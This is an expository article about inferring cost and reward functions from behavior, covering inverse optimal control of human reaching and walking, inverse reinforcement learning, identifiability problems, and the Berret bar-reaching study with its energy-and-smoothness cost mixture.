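# What Inverse Optimal Control of Human Movement Shows About Inferring Values from Behavior

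## Inferring a cost from movement and a reward from behavior

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding a cost function that some observed behavior minimizes. A cost function assigns a number to each possible behavior, and the method assumes that the agent makes this number as small as possible, or nearly so. Control engineers posed the problem in the 1960s, and researchers who study human movement later applied it to reaching, grasping and walking. Since 1998, computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem, inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer a reward function from behavior. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the agent maximizes it, and the two fields face much the same problem.

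Movement is a natural place to try the idea because the body can perform the same task in many ways. A hand can travel from a lap to a cup along any number of paths and at any number of speeds, yet people do it in much the same way. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) reports that when people reach between two points in a horizontal plane, the hand typically follows a nearly straight path and its speed rises and falls in a bell shape. This regularity suggests that the nervous system follows some rule to choose among possible movements, and that rule may be to minimize a cost.

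AI researchers want to infer rewards because the reward functions for many tasks, such as driving, are very hard to write by hand, while people can easily demonstrate good performance. Some also hope that a machine could learn what people value in the same way, and pursue that instead of a fixed, hand-written goal. Reward inference is the broader term for any method that estimates a reward function from human data, including people's comparisons of two outcomes and their corrections of a machine's behavior.

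### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Optimal control, the forward problem, computes a behavior from a cost, the dynamics and the constraints of the task. Dynamics are the rules by which commands change the state of the body or the world. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) gives the example of a person walking on a treadmill at a set speed for a long time. The cost is effort, the dynamics describe how muscle forces swing the legs and carry the trunk, and the constraint is that the walker has to stay on the belt. From these, one can compute the gait that keeps the walker on the belt with the least effort. Studies of people in these conditions have found that many measurable features of their gait keep metabolic energy use low.

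Reaching has the same structure. *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Explain Human Arm Reaching Control* describes the state of the arm by its joint angles, velocities and accelerations, and uses the rate of change of the joint torques (the turning forces at the shoulder and elbow) as the command. The constraints fix where the arm starts and ends.

The inverse problem runs the other way. The researcher has recordings of the behavior, takes the dynamics and constraints as known, and looks for the cost. Nobody can search through every possible function, as Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024) point out in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, so researchers narrow the search to a family of costs with a few adjustable numbers. The standard family is a weighted sum:

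C(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

Here x is a whole behavior, such as one complete reach. Each φ is a candidate cost that the researcher chose in advance (often called a "basis function" in the literature), and each w is a weight that sets how much that candidate counts. The weights are zero or positive, and by convention they often add up to one, because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the behavior. Inferring a cost then means inferring the m weights.

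The candidate cost terms usually come from physiology and concern mechanical energy or smoothness, according to Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*. For a simulated two-joint arm, the 2024 paper by Bečanović and colleagues penalizes five quantities: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the rate of change of joint torque. Each is squared and summed over the movement. A body might reasonably limit any of these, but the choices are still guesses, and *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* warns that researchers must choose such hypothetical components carefully for each experiment.

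The researcher also needs a behavioral model, which is an assumption about how the agent's cost determines what the agent does. The simplest is exact optimality, in which the person always performs the movement with the lowest cost. Noisy optimality lets the person depart from that movement, but departures that add more cost are rarer. Most movement studies also assume a single fixed cost, although Bečanović and colleagues (2024) note that few researchers believe people work this way. The cost may drift during a movement or differ from one repetition to the next. Researchers keep this simplification largely because finding even one fixed cost takes so much computation.

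### A person choosing a position

A small example shows how the inference works and where it can go wrong. A person picks a position x on a line. One candidate cost is the squared distance from 0 and another is the squared distance from 10, so the person feels a pull toward both ends. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is

C(x) = 0.3x² + 0.7(x − 10)²

The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero: 0.6x + 1.4(x − 10) = 0, which gives x = 7. This solution to the forward problem is the weighted average of the two targets, 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10. An observer who sees the person standing at 7 and knows that these are the only two costs can work backwards to recover the weights 0.3 and 0.7 exactly.

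Suppose the observer is less sure of the list and adds a third candidate, the squared distance from 5. Weights of 0 on the target at 0, 0.4 on the target at 10 and 0.6 on the new target at 5 also give x = 7, since 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. So does any weighted average of the old weights and the new ones. A cost is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions narrow it down to one answer, apart from harmless changes such as scale. The full set of costs that fit the data equally well is an equivalence class. Adding the third candidate made the weights unidentifiable, even though nothing about the person changed.

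The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions as long as the targets stay where they are. But if the target at 10 moves to 20, the original weights predict that the person will go to 14 (0.7 × 20), while the alternative weights predict 11 (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5). Both costs fit the old observation perfectly, but at least one of them is wrong about the new one. Observing where the person goes is an out-of-sample test, which checks an inferred cost against behavior that wasn't used to infer it.

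Suppose instead that, in the original setting, the observer finds the person at 12. No mixture of the candidate costs fits, because a weighted average of 0, 5 and 10 cannot exceed 10. Either the list lacks a cost that matters or some other assumption is false. A false assumption in the model is called misspecification, and it can concern the candidate costs, the dynamics, the constraints or the way the agent reasons. Misspecification is not always this easy to spot. If a wall that the observer doesn't know about stands at 7, a person who cares only about the target at 10 will stop at 7, and the observer will wrongly infer that they are also pulled toward 0.

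The same geometry holds for real movements, with more dimensions. Bečanović and colleagues (2022) analyzed candidate costs shaped like bowls, each with its own lowest point. The best behavior is again an average of the lowest points, and a steep bowl counts for more than a shallow one with the same weight. Each set of weights leads to one best behavior, but a whole region of possible weights can lead to the same behavior. They also propose testing the list of candidate costs by measuring the distance from the observed behavior to the nearest behavior that any choice of weights could produce. For the person at 12, that distance is 2. A large distance is evidence against the list, whatever weights the fitting procedure returns.

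### Two ways to estimate the weights

The observer could do the inversion by hand because there was only one number to explain. A recorded reach or walk contains hundreds of numbers, so researchers have mainly used two procedures to do the inversion.

The bilevel method finds weights by trial and error. The computer guesses a set of weights, solves the forward problem to find the best movement under them, and compares that movement with the recording. It then adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the mismatch stops shrinking. In the position example, it might start with equal weights on 0 and 10, which predict a position of 5. If the person is at 7, it shifts weight toward 10 until the prediction reaches 7. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2013), in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems*, describe the version that Katja Mombaur and colleagues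 developed for walking. An outer search proposes weights without using derivatives of the error, an inner solver computes the full movement, and the score is the squared difference between predicted and recorded movement, added up over time.

The method is easy to understand, and it scores guesses by how closely the predicted behavior matches the actual behavior, which is what most people would want to score. But it is slow, because every guess requires solving a complete optimal control problem. Even the simplest families of such nested problems are NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all of them quickly.

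The residual method skips the inner problem. At the bottom of a bowl the slope is zero, and constrained problems have a similar signature, known as the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker or KKT conditions. At an optimum, no small change that respects the constraints can lower the cost any further. In symbols, with h(x) = 0 for the constraints,

∇C(x) + ∇h(x)ᵀν = 0 and h(x) = 0

where ∇ means the slopes in every direction and the numbers ν, called multipliers, measure how strongly each constraint holds the behavior back. Someone solving the forward problem knows the weights and looks for the x that satisfies these equations. The residual method puts the recorded movement in for x and looks for the weights. Since the weights and the multipliers enter the equations only as multiplying factors, this is ordinary least squares, the same calculation that fits a line to a cloud of points. If no weights satisfy the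 equations exactly, the method picks those that leave the smallest remainder, or residual. It also has to rule out setting every weight to zero, because a cost of zero everywhere makes any behavior optimal.

In the two-target example, let w be the weight on the target at 10 and 1 − w the weight on the target at 0. The slope of the total cost at position x is then 2x − 20w. At x = 7 the slope is 14 − 20w, which is zero when w = 0.7, so one line of algebra replaces the whole search. At x = 12 the slope is 24 − 20w, which stays above zero for every w up to 1. The method returns w = 1, which leaves a residual slope of 4. That residual is harder to interpret than a miss of 2 units. Bečanović and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in real problems, where a good value of the residual can vary wildly from case to case.

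Johnson and colleagues extended the residual approach to movements that unfold continuously in time. They compared it with three earlier methods in simulations of a standard linear control problem, a unicycle-like vehicle and an elastic rod. Their method was faster. It came closer to the true cost than the others when the simulated system departed slightly from the assumed model, and did about as well when the departure was large. These tests used perfect recordings, however, and later work has found the residual method very sensitive to measurement noise. In 2024, Bečanović and colleagues proposed an intermediate method that searches for the weights and the predicted movement at the same time. It requires the prediction, rather than the noisy recording, to satisfy the KKT conditions. In simulated reaches by a two-joint arm, it gave the same answers as the bilevel method about 15 times faster.

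Machine learning also uses nested searches. Johnson and colleagues include one in their comparison, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, who wanted to automate driving and flying tasks that need an expert at the controls. Their method summarizes each trajectory by its total on each candidate cost, before weighting. It starts with random weights and computes the best trajectory for them. It then looks for weights that make the expert's weighted total lower than that of every trajectory found so far, by as wide a margin as possible, and solves the forward problem again with those weights. It repeats these steps until the margin is negligible. The method guarantees that at least one of the computed trajectories will then match the expert's totals to within a chosen tolerance. The weights may still differ from the expert's own, but that may not matter to someone who wants a helicopter to fly well.

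### From Kalman's question to walking paths

The inverse problem in control theory is to find the costs for which a given control rule is best. Rudolf Kalman, a founder of modern control theory, gave it its best-known early treatment in 1964, after Kalaba and Bellman had published *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* (1963). The motive was practical. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) explain that designers at the time would pick a cost, compute the control rule that minimized it, and change the cost until the rule seemed good. The real standard was the designer's judgment, so it made sense to start from the rule and work back to the cost.

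Without restrictions, any rule, even an unstable one, is optimal for some cost, so knowing that a rule is optimal is uninformative. Kalman therefore considered only linear systems with constant coefficients and a single command, costs made of squared terms, and controllers that can measure every relevant variable. Within those limits, he showed that a rule is optimal for some cost exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the system's components.

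Obermayer and Muckler then did something that looks very modern, and turned Kalman's mathematics on people. Their data came from experiments on manual tracking, in which a person moves a control to cancel an error on a display. Psychologists and engineers already suspected that such operators optimize something; a 1957 study that the report quotes calls them "optimalizing", while admitting that nobody could specify the optimum. In the simplest case the calculation fits in a line. Let x be the error and u the person's command, and suppose that the cost adds up Qx² + u² over time, with the weight on the command fixed at 1. If the person reacts in proportion to the error with strength K, and the person's lag has time constant 1/a, then that reaction is optimal when

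Q = K(K + 2a)

A stronger reaction to the same error suggests a greater concern with error. With more variables, there were more possible weights than equations, so Obermayer and Muckler set the weights on products of different variables to zero and solved for the rest.

The results were discouraging. Some of the weights were negative, as if the operators wanted certain errors to grow, and the values showed little consistency. In one set of eight fitted models, the weight on the third variable was negative every time. There was generally only one subject per condition, so the data show little about tracking itself. The two researchers suspected that the weights were negative because the fitted models had left out a variable to which the operators were responding. When they added one to a single model, a moderate weight on it was enough to remove the problem. They also considered that people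 might minimize something other than squared error, in which case good performance would look bad under the assumed form of the cost.

From the 1980s on, movement scientists worked directly, proposing one cost, computing the movement that minimizes it, and comparing the result with how people move. In 1985, Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that the hand minimizes jerk. In 1989, Yoji Uno, Mitsuo Kawato and Rinji Suzuki proposed that the arm minimizes the change in joint torque. In 1998, Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed that people minimize the variance of where the movement ends, given that larger commands are noisier. These are quite different claims about the nervous system, but Berret and colleagues judge all three fully acceptable as predictions of point-to-point reaching in the horizontal plane.

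Also in 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine is given a reward and learns by trial and error how to collect it. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from how an agent acts. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that Russell suggested using the idea to model human and animal behavior, because such models are hard to specify by hand. The AI version was therefore also linked to living creatures from the start, but the suggestion covers foraging as well as walking, and it doesn't establish that the movement studies were his source. Two years later Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two purposes for the method: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out which reward a natural system optimizes. They worked with Markov decision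 processes, in which an agent moves between states and each action sets the odds of the next state, and they began by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given way of acting is optimal. According to the survey, one reason to learn a reward rather than copy a habit is that a small change in the environment can make the habit useless while the reward still applies.

Some ideas passed from machine learning back to the study of movement. According to Bečanović and colleagues (2024), the idea that a combination of objectives might predict behavior better than any single one emerged first in reinforcement learning, and Mombaur and colleagues popularized the inverse approach for human motion in 2010. That team used motion capture to record people walking to a goal, inferred the weights of the objectives behind their paths, and ran the resulting model on a humanoid robot. A companion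 paper, *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach to Human Motion Modeling* (Mombaur, Laumond and Truong, 2011), presents the method as a way to transfer biological motion to robots. *Generation of human walking paths* later reported simpler costs that reproduced people's paths significantly better than earlier proposals, and attributed part of the improvement to describing the path by distance covered instead of by time. In 2011 Berret and colleagues applied the bilevel method to arm movements, using a task in which people reached for a long vertical bar instead of a point.

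## The case that behavior reveals what is being optimized

Some features of human movement barely change with the movement's size, speed, load or direction. Berret and colleagues take this regularity as a sign that the nervous system "overcomes the redundancy of movement accomplishment by following some specific rules or principles". If one of those rules is to minimize a cost, then the movements the nervous system selects are evidence about that cost, and a researcher who sets the right task should be able to identify it.

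A memorized habit would be just as regular, so the better evidence that people optimize a cost is how their movements change with circumstances. When a pointing task demands more accuracy in the same amount of time, people tense opposing muscles together, which uses more energy. When their muscles are tired, they balance accuracy against saving energy differently in fast elbow movements. Unlike a stored movement, a trade-off between costs explains both adjustments.

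Berret and colleagues distinguish "objective" costs, which come from the task, such as inaccuracy, from "subjective" costs, which come from the body, such as energy. Earlier experiments had shown that people trade objective costs against subjective ones. Nobody had established whether the nervous system also mixes several subjective costs, and the group designed its bar experiment to find out.

### Reward as the definition of a task

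AI researchers make a parallel argument. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell hold that the reward function, rather than the policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation), is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes this line in explaining the method.

A reward can be more succinct than a policy. In a board game with 10,000 positions, a policy is a list of 10,000 moves, while the reward may be a single number attached to winning. A reward also transfers better to new situations. In the earlier example of the person choosing a position on a line, the policy "go to 7" is useless once a target moves, but the true weights still predict the new position. On this view, a reward explains the behavior that a policy only records. Owain Evans and a co-author note that others, most prominently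 Stuart Russell, have proposed inverse reinforcement learning as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

Ng and Russell's claim is a premise, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) call it a "presupposition". Ng and Russell themselves named a key issue, which is that many rewards fit the same policy. As a heuristic, they preferred the reward under which the observed policy most clearly beats the alternatives. Later theory has cast more doubt on the premise. Littman, Precup, Singh and their co-authors (2021) proved that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step, can express certain tasks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves, for a wide class of behavioral models, that a reward learned under one set of dynamics may fail under another, even when the two are nearly the same. A learned reward may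 still transfer well in a particular case.

### Why a bar separates costs that a point does not

Standard reaching experiments fix where the hand starts and stops. This leaves little room for its path to vary, so quite different cost functions predict nearly the same path. The differences between their predictions are often smaller than the ordinary variation from one reach to the next, or than the error from using a simplified model of the arm.

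Berret and colleagues therefore removed a constraint by asking people to touch a tall vertical bar at any height they liked. If a cost governs the movement, it now has to determine the endpoint as well as the path, and different costs predict different endpoints. Minimizing hand jerk moves the finger along the shortest straight path to the bar. Minimizing jerk at the joints produces a straight line in joint angles, which is generally a curved path through space. Minimizing torque makes the arm use gravity as much as possible. The group first tested the idea in simulation, where paths that minimize hand jerk differed from those that minimize torque change much more when the targets were lines than when they were points.

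Twenty people took part, 16 of them men, aged 18 to 31. Each sat with the bar in front of the right shoulder, at 85% of arm's length. Two light sticks held the wrist stiff, so that the reach came from the shoulder and elbow. The bar was 2.5 meters tall and had no marked target, and participants couldn't see its ends without moving their head or trunk. They started from one of five arm postures, looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it in a single movement. The experimenter didn't tell them where to touch the bar or how to get there. Each person made 20 reaches from each posture, for a total of 2,000.

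From a given starting posture, people used only a small part of the bar they could reach. The height at which they touched it had a standard deviation of 4.5 cm on average, about 5% of the reachable length. The preferred height depended on the starting posture, and so did the shape of the path, which arched above the straight line from four of the postures and sagged below it from the fifth. Two of the 20 participants were exceptions. One touched points all along the bar, and the other became much more variable in the second half of the session. The consistency of the remaining 18 is good evidence that something narrows the choice even when the task doesn't, but it doesn't show what that something is.

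### Eight candidate costs and one set of weights per person

The group took eight candidate costs from earlier work on arm movements.

| Candidate cost | What it adds up over the movement |
|---|---|
| Hand jerk | Squared jerk of the fingertip |
| Angle jerk | Squared jerk of the shoulder and elbow angles |
| Angle acceleration | Squared acceleration of the same angles |
| Torque change | Squared rate of change of the joint torques |
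| Torque | Squared joint torques |
| Geodesic | Length of the path through the possible arm postures, with distances based on the arm's kinetic energy |
| Energy | Absolute mechanical work, which is torque times joint speed with the sign ignored |
| Effort | Squared motor command, a stand-in for the activity of motor neurons |

Angle jerk and angle acceleration are so alike that the group draws conclusions only about "joint smoothness", which covers both.

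Berret and colleagues fitted the weights with the bilevel method. For each guess at the weights, they computed the best reach to the bar from each of the five postures, modeling the arm as two rigid links moving in a vertical plane under gravity. They then compared these reaches with the person's average recorded path from each posture and scored the guess by adding two worst-case errors: the largest distance between the predicted and recorded paths, and the largest difference in how far the two bow away from a straight line. They included the bowing because a path that wobbled around the recorded one could otherwise have scored well. Fitting all 20 people required solving roughly 10,000 forward problems.

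One set of eight weights, seven of them free, had to reproduce five quite different reaches, which is a harder test than fitting each reach separately. Ng and Russell's point about succinctness also applies here, since these few numbers describe five whole trajectories.

### A mixture of energy and smoothness

Energy made up about 40% of the total cost on average and joint smoothness about 35%. Fifteen of the 20 people showed essentially this mixture. Hand jerk, torque and the geodesic cost appeared irregularly, at about 8% on average, while torque change and effort contributed almost nothing. Even when the researchers fitted only the two postures with the straightest paths, they couldn't reproduce the slight upward arch without including energy.

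Mean fitting errors ranged from 1.7 to 6.5 cm across participants and averaged about 3.6 cm. Each figure is the mean of the two worst-case errors across the five postures, so the typical gap between the predicted and recorded paths was smaller. The reaches covered 30 to 70 cm, so this is a respectable fit for a two-link arm model with no muscles and no specified endpoint.

Berret and colleagues also suggest why these two costs would go together. Saving energy delays fatigue, and moving smoothly protects muscles and joints from injury, so both help keep the body in working order. Minimizing one doesn't necessarily keep the other low, because the most economical movement may be jerky and the smoothest may waste energy. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and similar explanations could be given for several of the costs that dropped out.

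### Why a weight differs from a contribution

The 40% and 35% are contributions to the total cost, and it would be a mistake to read them as weights. A contribution is the weight multiplied by the value of that cost for the best movement, divided by the total:

contribution of cost i = wᵢφᵢ(x) / C(x)

A cost's weight can differ greatly from its contribution because the costs are measured in different units. Energy's weight was roughly ten times that of angle acceleration, yet the two contributed similar amounts. For the participant whom the group treats as most typical, the geodesic cost had the second-largest weight but contributed less than 1%. If the group had measured angles in degrees instead of radians, every squared acceleration would have been about 3,300 times larger and its weight would have had to be smaller by the same factor, so its contribution would have stayed the same.

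This makes contributions the more sensible figure to report, but they don't measure how much a person cares about something either. The person standing at 7 on the line had a weight of 0.3 on the target at 0 and 0.7 on the target at 10. At 7, the first cost is 0.3 × 7² = 14.7 and the second is 0.7 × 3² = 6.3. The target with the smaller weight therefore contributes 70% of the total, because the person is standing much closer to the other target and little of that cost is left. Similarly, a 40% contribution from energy means that the best reach still uses a good deal of energy in the units of the inferred cost, not that energy is 40% of what the nervous system cares about. Contributions also changed with the starting posture for one person with one set of weights.

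### How much the fit supports

The group fixed the weights at 10 for energy to 1 for angle acceleration and used them for all 20 people, which was a sensible guard against overfitting. They then simulated the reaches under this mixture and under each cost alone to compare them.

The mixture wasn't the most accurate on every measure. Its predictions of the height at which people touched the bar were off by about 8 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm for joint smoothness alone. Energy alone was off by about 11 cm, and effort, the worst of the eight, by up to 23 cm. The mixture and joint smoothness predicted the overall direction of the reach equally well, with an average error of 4 degrees.

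The mixture's advantage was in the shape of the path. Across the five postures, its predicted curvature correlated with the recorded curvature at 0.97, against 0.69 for joint smoothness. From two of the postures, joint smoothness alone predicted paths that sagged strongly and energy alone predicted paths that arched too much, while people's paths arched slightly. A blend of two models that err in opposite directions will often fit the data better than either one, whether or not the nervous system combines the two costs. The better fit to curvature is therefore weaker evidence for a combined cost function than the correlation suggests.

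The group also chose the mixture by fitting it to reaches from all five postures, the same reaches used in the comparison, so the comparison is not an out-of-sample test. Two smaller checks come closer. The group reports that the mixture accurately predicts reaches to known points. In the other check, which is too small to settle much, two people reached for a horizontal bar in the horizontal plane, where gravity matters less. The torque, torque change and effort models still did worse than energy, the geodesic cost or the mixture.

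The two participants who had wandered over the bar supply further evidence, because their fits gave energy no weight. Berret and colleagues find this telling, since touching the bar at arbitrary heights is a poor way to save energy. They add that the fitting errors for these two, 6.1 and 6.2 cm, were significantly larger than for the others. But another participant had the largest error, 6.5 cm, so a poor fit doesn't single these two out as the missing energy term does. The evidence is still limited, because the fitting used only each person's average path, which leaves out the wandering itself.

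The group concedes some limits. They don't claim that their weights are the only ones that would fit, and the existing theorems on uniqueness covered simpler problems without dynamics. They also can't rule out local minima, where the search settles on weights that are better than their neighbors but not the best overall. They restarted the search from random weights and got fairly stable answers, and their conclusions held under a second measure of error that accounted for each person's variability. These checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of the search, but they can't exclude a quite different mixture that fits equally well. The model also leaves out opposing muscles, though the group's simulations suggested that this made little difference to most of the costs. A later study of the same kind of task used a muscle-driven arm.

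The geodesic cost, already among the candidates, is a more awkward rival to the mixture because it has no weights to tune and did reasonably well on both endpoint and curvature. Berret and colleagues admit that one may wonder whether the mixture's better fit is worth its extra complexity. They answer that, according to later mathematical work, geodesic paths both maximize smoothness and minimize effort, so even this cost amounts to a combination. That preserves the idea that movement serves two ends, but it also means that the number of costs depends partly on how one writes them down. This makes it harder to say that the nervous system literally stores two costs and adds them.

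### What would count as proof

Berret and colleagues acknowledge that a theory like theirs, which lets the nervous system combine different costs for different tasks, would be "very powerful for explaining almost every experimental fact and could be unfalsifiable". They try to limit that freedom by admitting only costs with a physiological meaning, which excludes arbitrary polynomials that might fit better, and by proposing that subjective costs are deeply anchored in the body while objective costs vary with the task.

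That proposal can be tested. Someone jumping as high as possible should put less weight on energy but still move smoothly enough to avoid injury. The group also suggests testing whether energy and smoothness remain in the mixture when strict task demands and explicit rewards shape the movement. To explain the missed endpoints, they suggest that the nervous system might hold the contributions of energy and smoothness constant and adjust the weights for each starting posture, which a model with fixed weights could not capture. This idea is testable, but it gives the theory more room to fit whatever people do, so the theory would need to predict the adjustments in advance.

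Vu, Isableu and Berret (2016), in *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement*, tested the combination hypothesis under changing conditions. People pointed at a horizontal surface, again with no set endpoint, at three speeds and with or without a load on the forearm. Moving one part of the arm exerts a turning force on the others, called interaction torque, which grows with speed and load. A person can cancel this torque or use it to help the movement. Participants used it, and more so when they moved faster or carried the load. They also touched the surface closer to their body. No single type of cost reproduced all these results. Vu and colleagues needed a mixture of costs on the motion itself, on forces and on energy, and the motion costs made up less of the mixture when interaction torque contributed more to the movement.

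A second task, with different movements, also required a mixture of costs, which supports the hypothesis. The share of each cost changed between conditions, which is harder to interpret. Proponents would say that the nervous system adapts its priorities to speed and load. Skeptics could say that the true cost never changed and that the candidate costs only approximate it, so a different mixture fits best in each condition.

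Simulated agents offer cleaner evidence because the researcher knows what they are optimizing. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) describes a method that infers an agent's reward together with its beliefs about the dynamics. The method computes optimal behavior across the whole range of possible models, then selects the model that makes the observed actions most likely. It recovered the true model of simulated agents to within the error expected from limited data. This shows that behavior can contain enough information to identify a reward, at least when the agent optimizes and the true reward is among the options, neither of which is known to hold for people.

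For people, then, the persuasive evidence would be prediction across settings. If a cost function really selects a person's movements, weights inferred in one setting should predict that person's movements in another, and do so better than rival cost functions with as many adjustable parameters. Ng and Russell's claim about transferability commits them to much the same standard. Data from the bar experiment already allow a modest version of this test, in which the weights are fitted to four of the postures and used to predict where and how each person reaches from the fifth.

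## Two arguments against reading an inferred cost as a preference

A cost function could predict how a person will move in a new setting and still not describe anything the person wants. One reason is that an inferred cost may only summarize behavior. Such a summary is useful if it predicts well, even if nothing in the nervous system corresponds to it. A more radical argument, from AI safety research, is that an observer cannot identify a person's values from any amount of behavior without adding assumptions that behavior cannot test.

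### An inferred cost as a summary that predicts

The summary view fits robotics best. A robot that works beside people needs to predict where their arms will go, but it doesn't need to know why. In *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson recorded two people who stood shoulder to shoulder at a table and placed colored balls on pegs. The candidate costs were 16 distances between the two people's arms and pelvises, plus several measures of smoothness. The team generated many altered versions of each recorded reach and looked for weights that gave the recorded reach a low cost compared with the altered ones. A planning program then used the learned cost to predict new reaches, and revised each prediction as the partner moved.

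A cost learned from just seven recorded reaches predicted new reaches better than the baseline methods did. The team calls the results preliminary, and the data came from a single pair of people. The team's working hypothesis was that each reach is optimal for some unknown cost, but the predictions would be just as useful to a robot if that hypothesis were false.

Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2019), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, took a similar approach with three people, who each handled one end of a jointed object while a robot changed its position. They inferred constraints as well as costs, and found that limits on shoulder movement helped predict individual movements with low error. Their method also lets researchers fit the model only to stretches of movement where optimal planning is a plausible assumption, leaving out those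 where the person is mainly reacting. This makes sense for forecasting, but the resulting cost describes only part of what the person did.

The same reasoning applies to transferring human costs to machines. Mombaur's team ran its model of human walking paths on a humanoid robot, which had motors instead of muscles, so the weights could hardly represent in the robot what they might represent in a person. The model still produced human-looking paths with those weights. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* classifies such models as explanations of why a behavior is useful, which don't have to specify a detailed mechanism.

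### Matching an expert without finding the expert's reward

An algorithm can be guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the expert it learns from even if the reward it infers is wrong. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, could drive competently but didn't believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They suggest the true reward may be "personal happiness", which is hard to express as a function of where the cars are. They also cite the minimum-jerk and minimum-torque-change models of arm movement as examples of simple rewards that explain complicated behavior.

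Their method matches the expert's totals on each feature, as they call a candidate cost. Since they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy π is the same weighted sum of its average totals μ₁(π) to μₖ(π), with later steps counting slightly less:

value(π) = w₁μ₁(π) + w₂μ₂(π) + … + wₖμₖ(π)

If the machine and the expert have the same totals, they have the same value whatever the weights are. Suppose an expert driver and the machine both have totals of 60 for staying in the middle lane and 2 for following too closely. One observer may think the driver loves the middle lane, and another that the driver mainly hates following too closely. Under either interpretation, the machine drives as well as the driver. If the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, the two values differ by at most ε for any weights whose sizes add up to no more than one.

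The proof never uses the expert's actual weights, and Abbeel and Ng state that the algorithm need not recover them. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an intuitive picture in which the weights act as a classifier that tells the expert apart from the machine. The machine is trained to be indistinguishable from the expert, so the "reward" is a tool for making a good copy.

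Abbeel and Ng prove that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features rather than the number of possible situations. They tested it on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, with rewards hidden in a few of its 64 regions and a 30% chance that any move would send the agent in a random direction. Two versions of the algorithm approached the expert's totals at similar rates. If the list of features is incomplete, the machine may do worse than the expert, but the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest part of the true reward that the features miss.

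### Costs rewritten as expectations

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has argued that a theory of behavior can do without cost functions. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) object that explaining behavior in terms of value is circular, because optimal behavior maximizes value, but value is defined as whatever function optimal behavior maximizes. In their alternative, active inference, an organism has prior beliefs about the states it will occupy and acts so that its sensations fit them. It minimizes surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability of what it senses.

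A simplified case shows how a cost turns into a belief. Give each behavior x the probability

P(x) = e^(−C(x)) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The surprise is then −ln P(x) = C(x) + ln Z. Since ln Z is the same for every behavior, the cheapest behavior is also the least surprising. A person who seems to want to save energy could equally be someone who expects to move economically. The full theory is more complicated, because the organism has to infer the state of the world from its senses and minimizes an upper bound on surprise.

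Friston and colleagues show that prior beliefs can specify any optimal policy. They present this as a way to fit optimal control into a larger framework, so they don't dispute the movements it predicts. *Modeling motor control in continuous-time* (2023) describes an advantage of active inference, which is that it covers several aspects of motor control without a separate cost function for each.

But the rewriting works in both directions, so it doesn't show that people lack costs. A researcher who inferred prior beliefs from recorded reaches would face the same ambiguities as one who inferred weights. Friston and colleagues trace the beliefs to slower processes such as learning and evolution, and to a basic drive to reduce uncertainty, but that theory needs its own evidence. Their charge of circularity is strongest when a researcher fits a cost to the same movements it is supposed to explain.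 If the researcher fixes the cost in advance, its predictions about the next movement can be wrong, so the explanation isn't a tautology.

### When the summary is safe to use

In *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs* (Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013), eight people pushed or pulled on a handle to steer a dot toward a target on a screen, and earned points for landing close to it. In some blocks, the middle of the screen was the edge of a virtual cliff, and a strong force dragged down any dot that slipped below it. Other blocks added random disturbances as well. The scoring rule stayed the same throughout. The team fitted seven numbers per person in the plain version of the task, then tested whether they predicted that person's behavior near the cliff.

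The predictions got the general trends right, but Berniker and colleagues couldn't conclude that people kept the same sense of effort across settings. The result is a qualified success as a working summary, but it is inconclusive about what effort means to the nervous system. The researchers suspect that the standard squared form of the cost may be inadequate for the question.

A cost that summarizes recorded behavior is safest to use when new conditions resemble the recorded ones. Mainprice and colleagues claim only that their cost generalizes to tasks similar to those they recorded. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee likewise holds for the dynamics under which the expert gave the demonstrations. In a different environment, the policy that matched the expert's totals may no longer match what the expert would achieve, and optimizing the wrong weights may produce very different behavior from the expert's.

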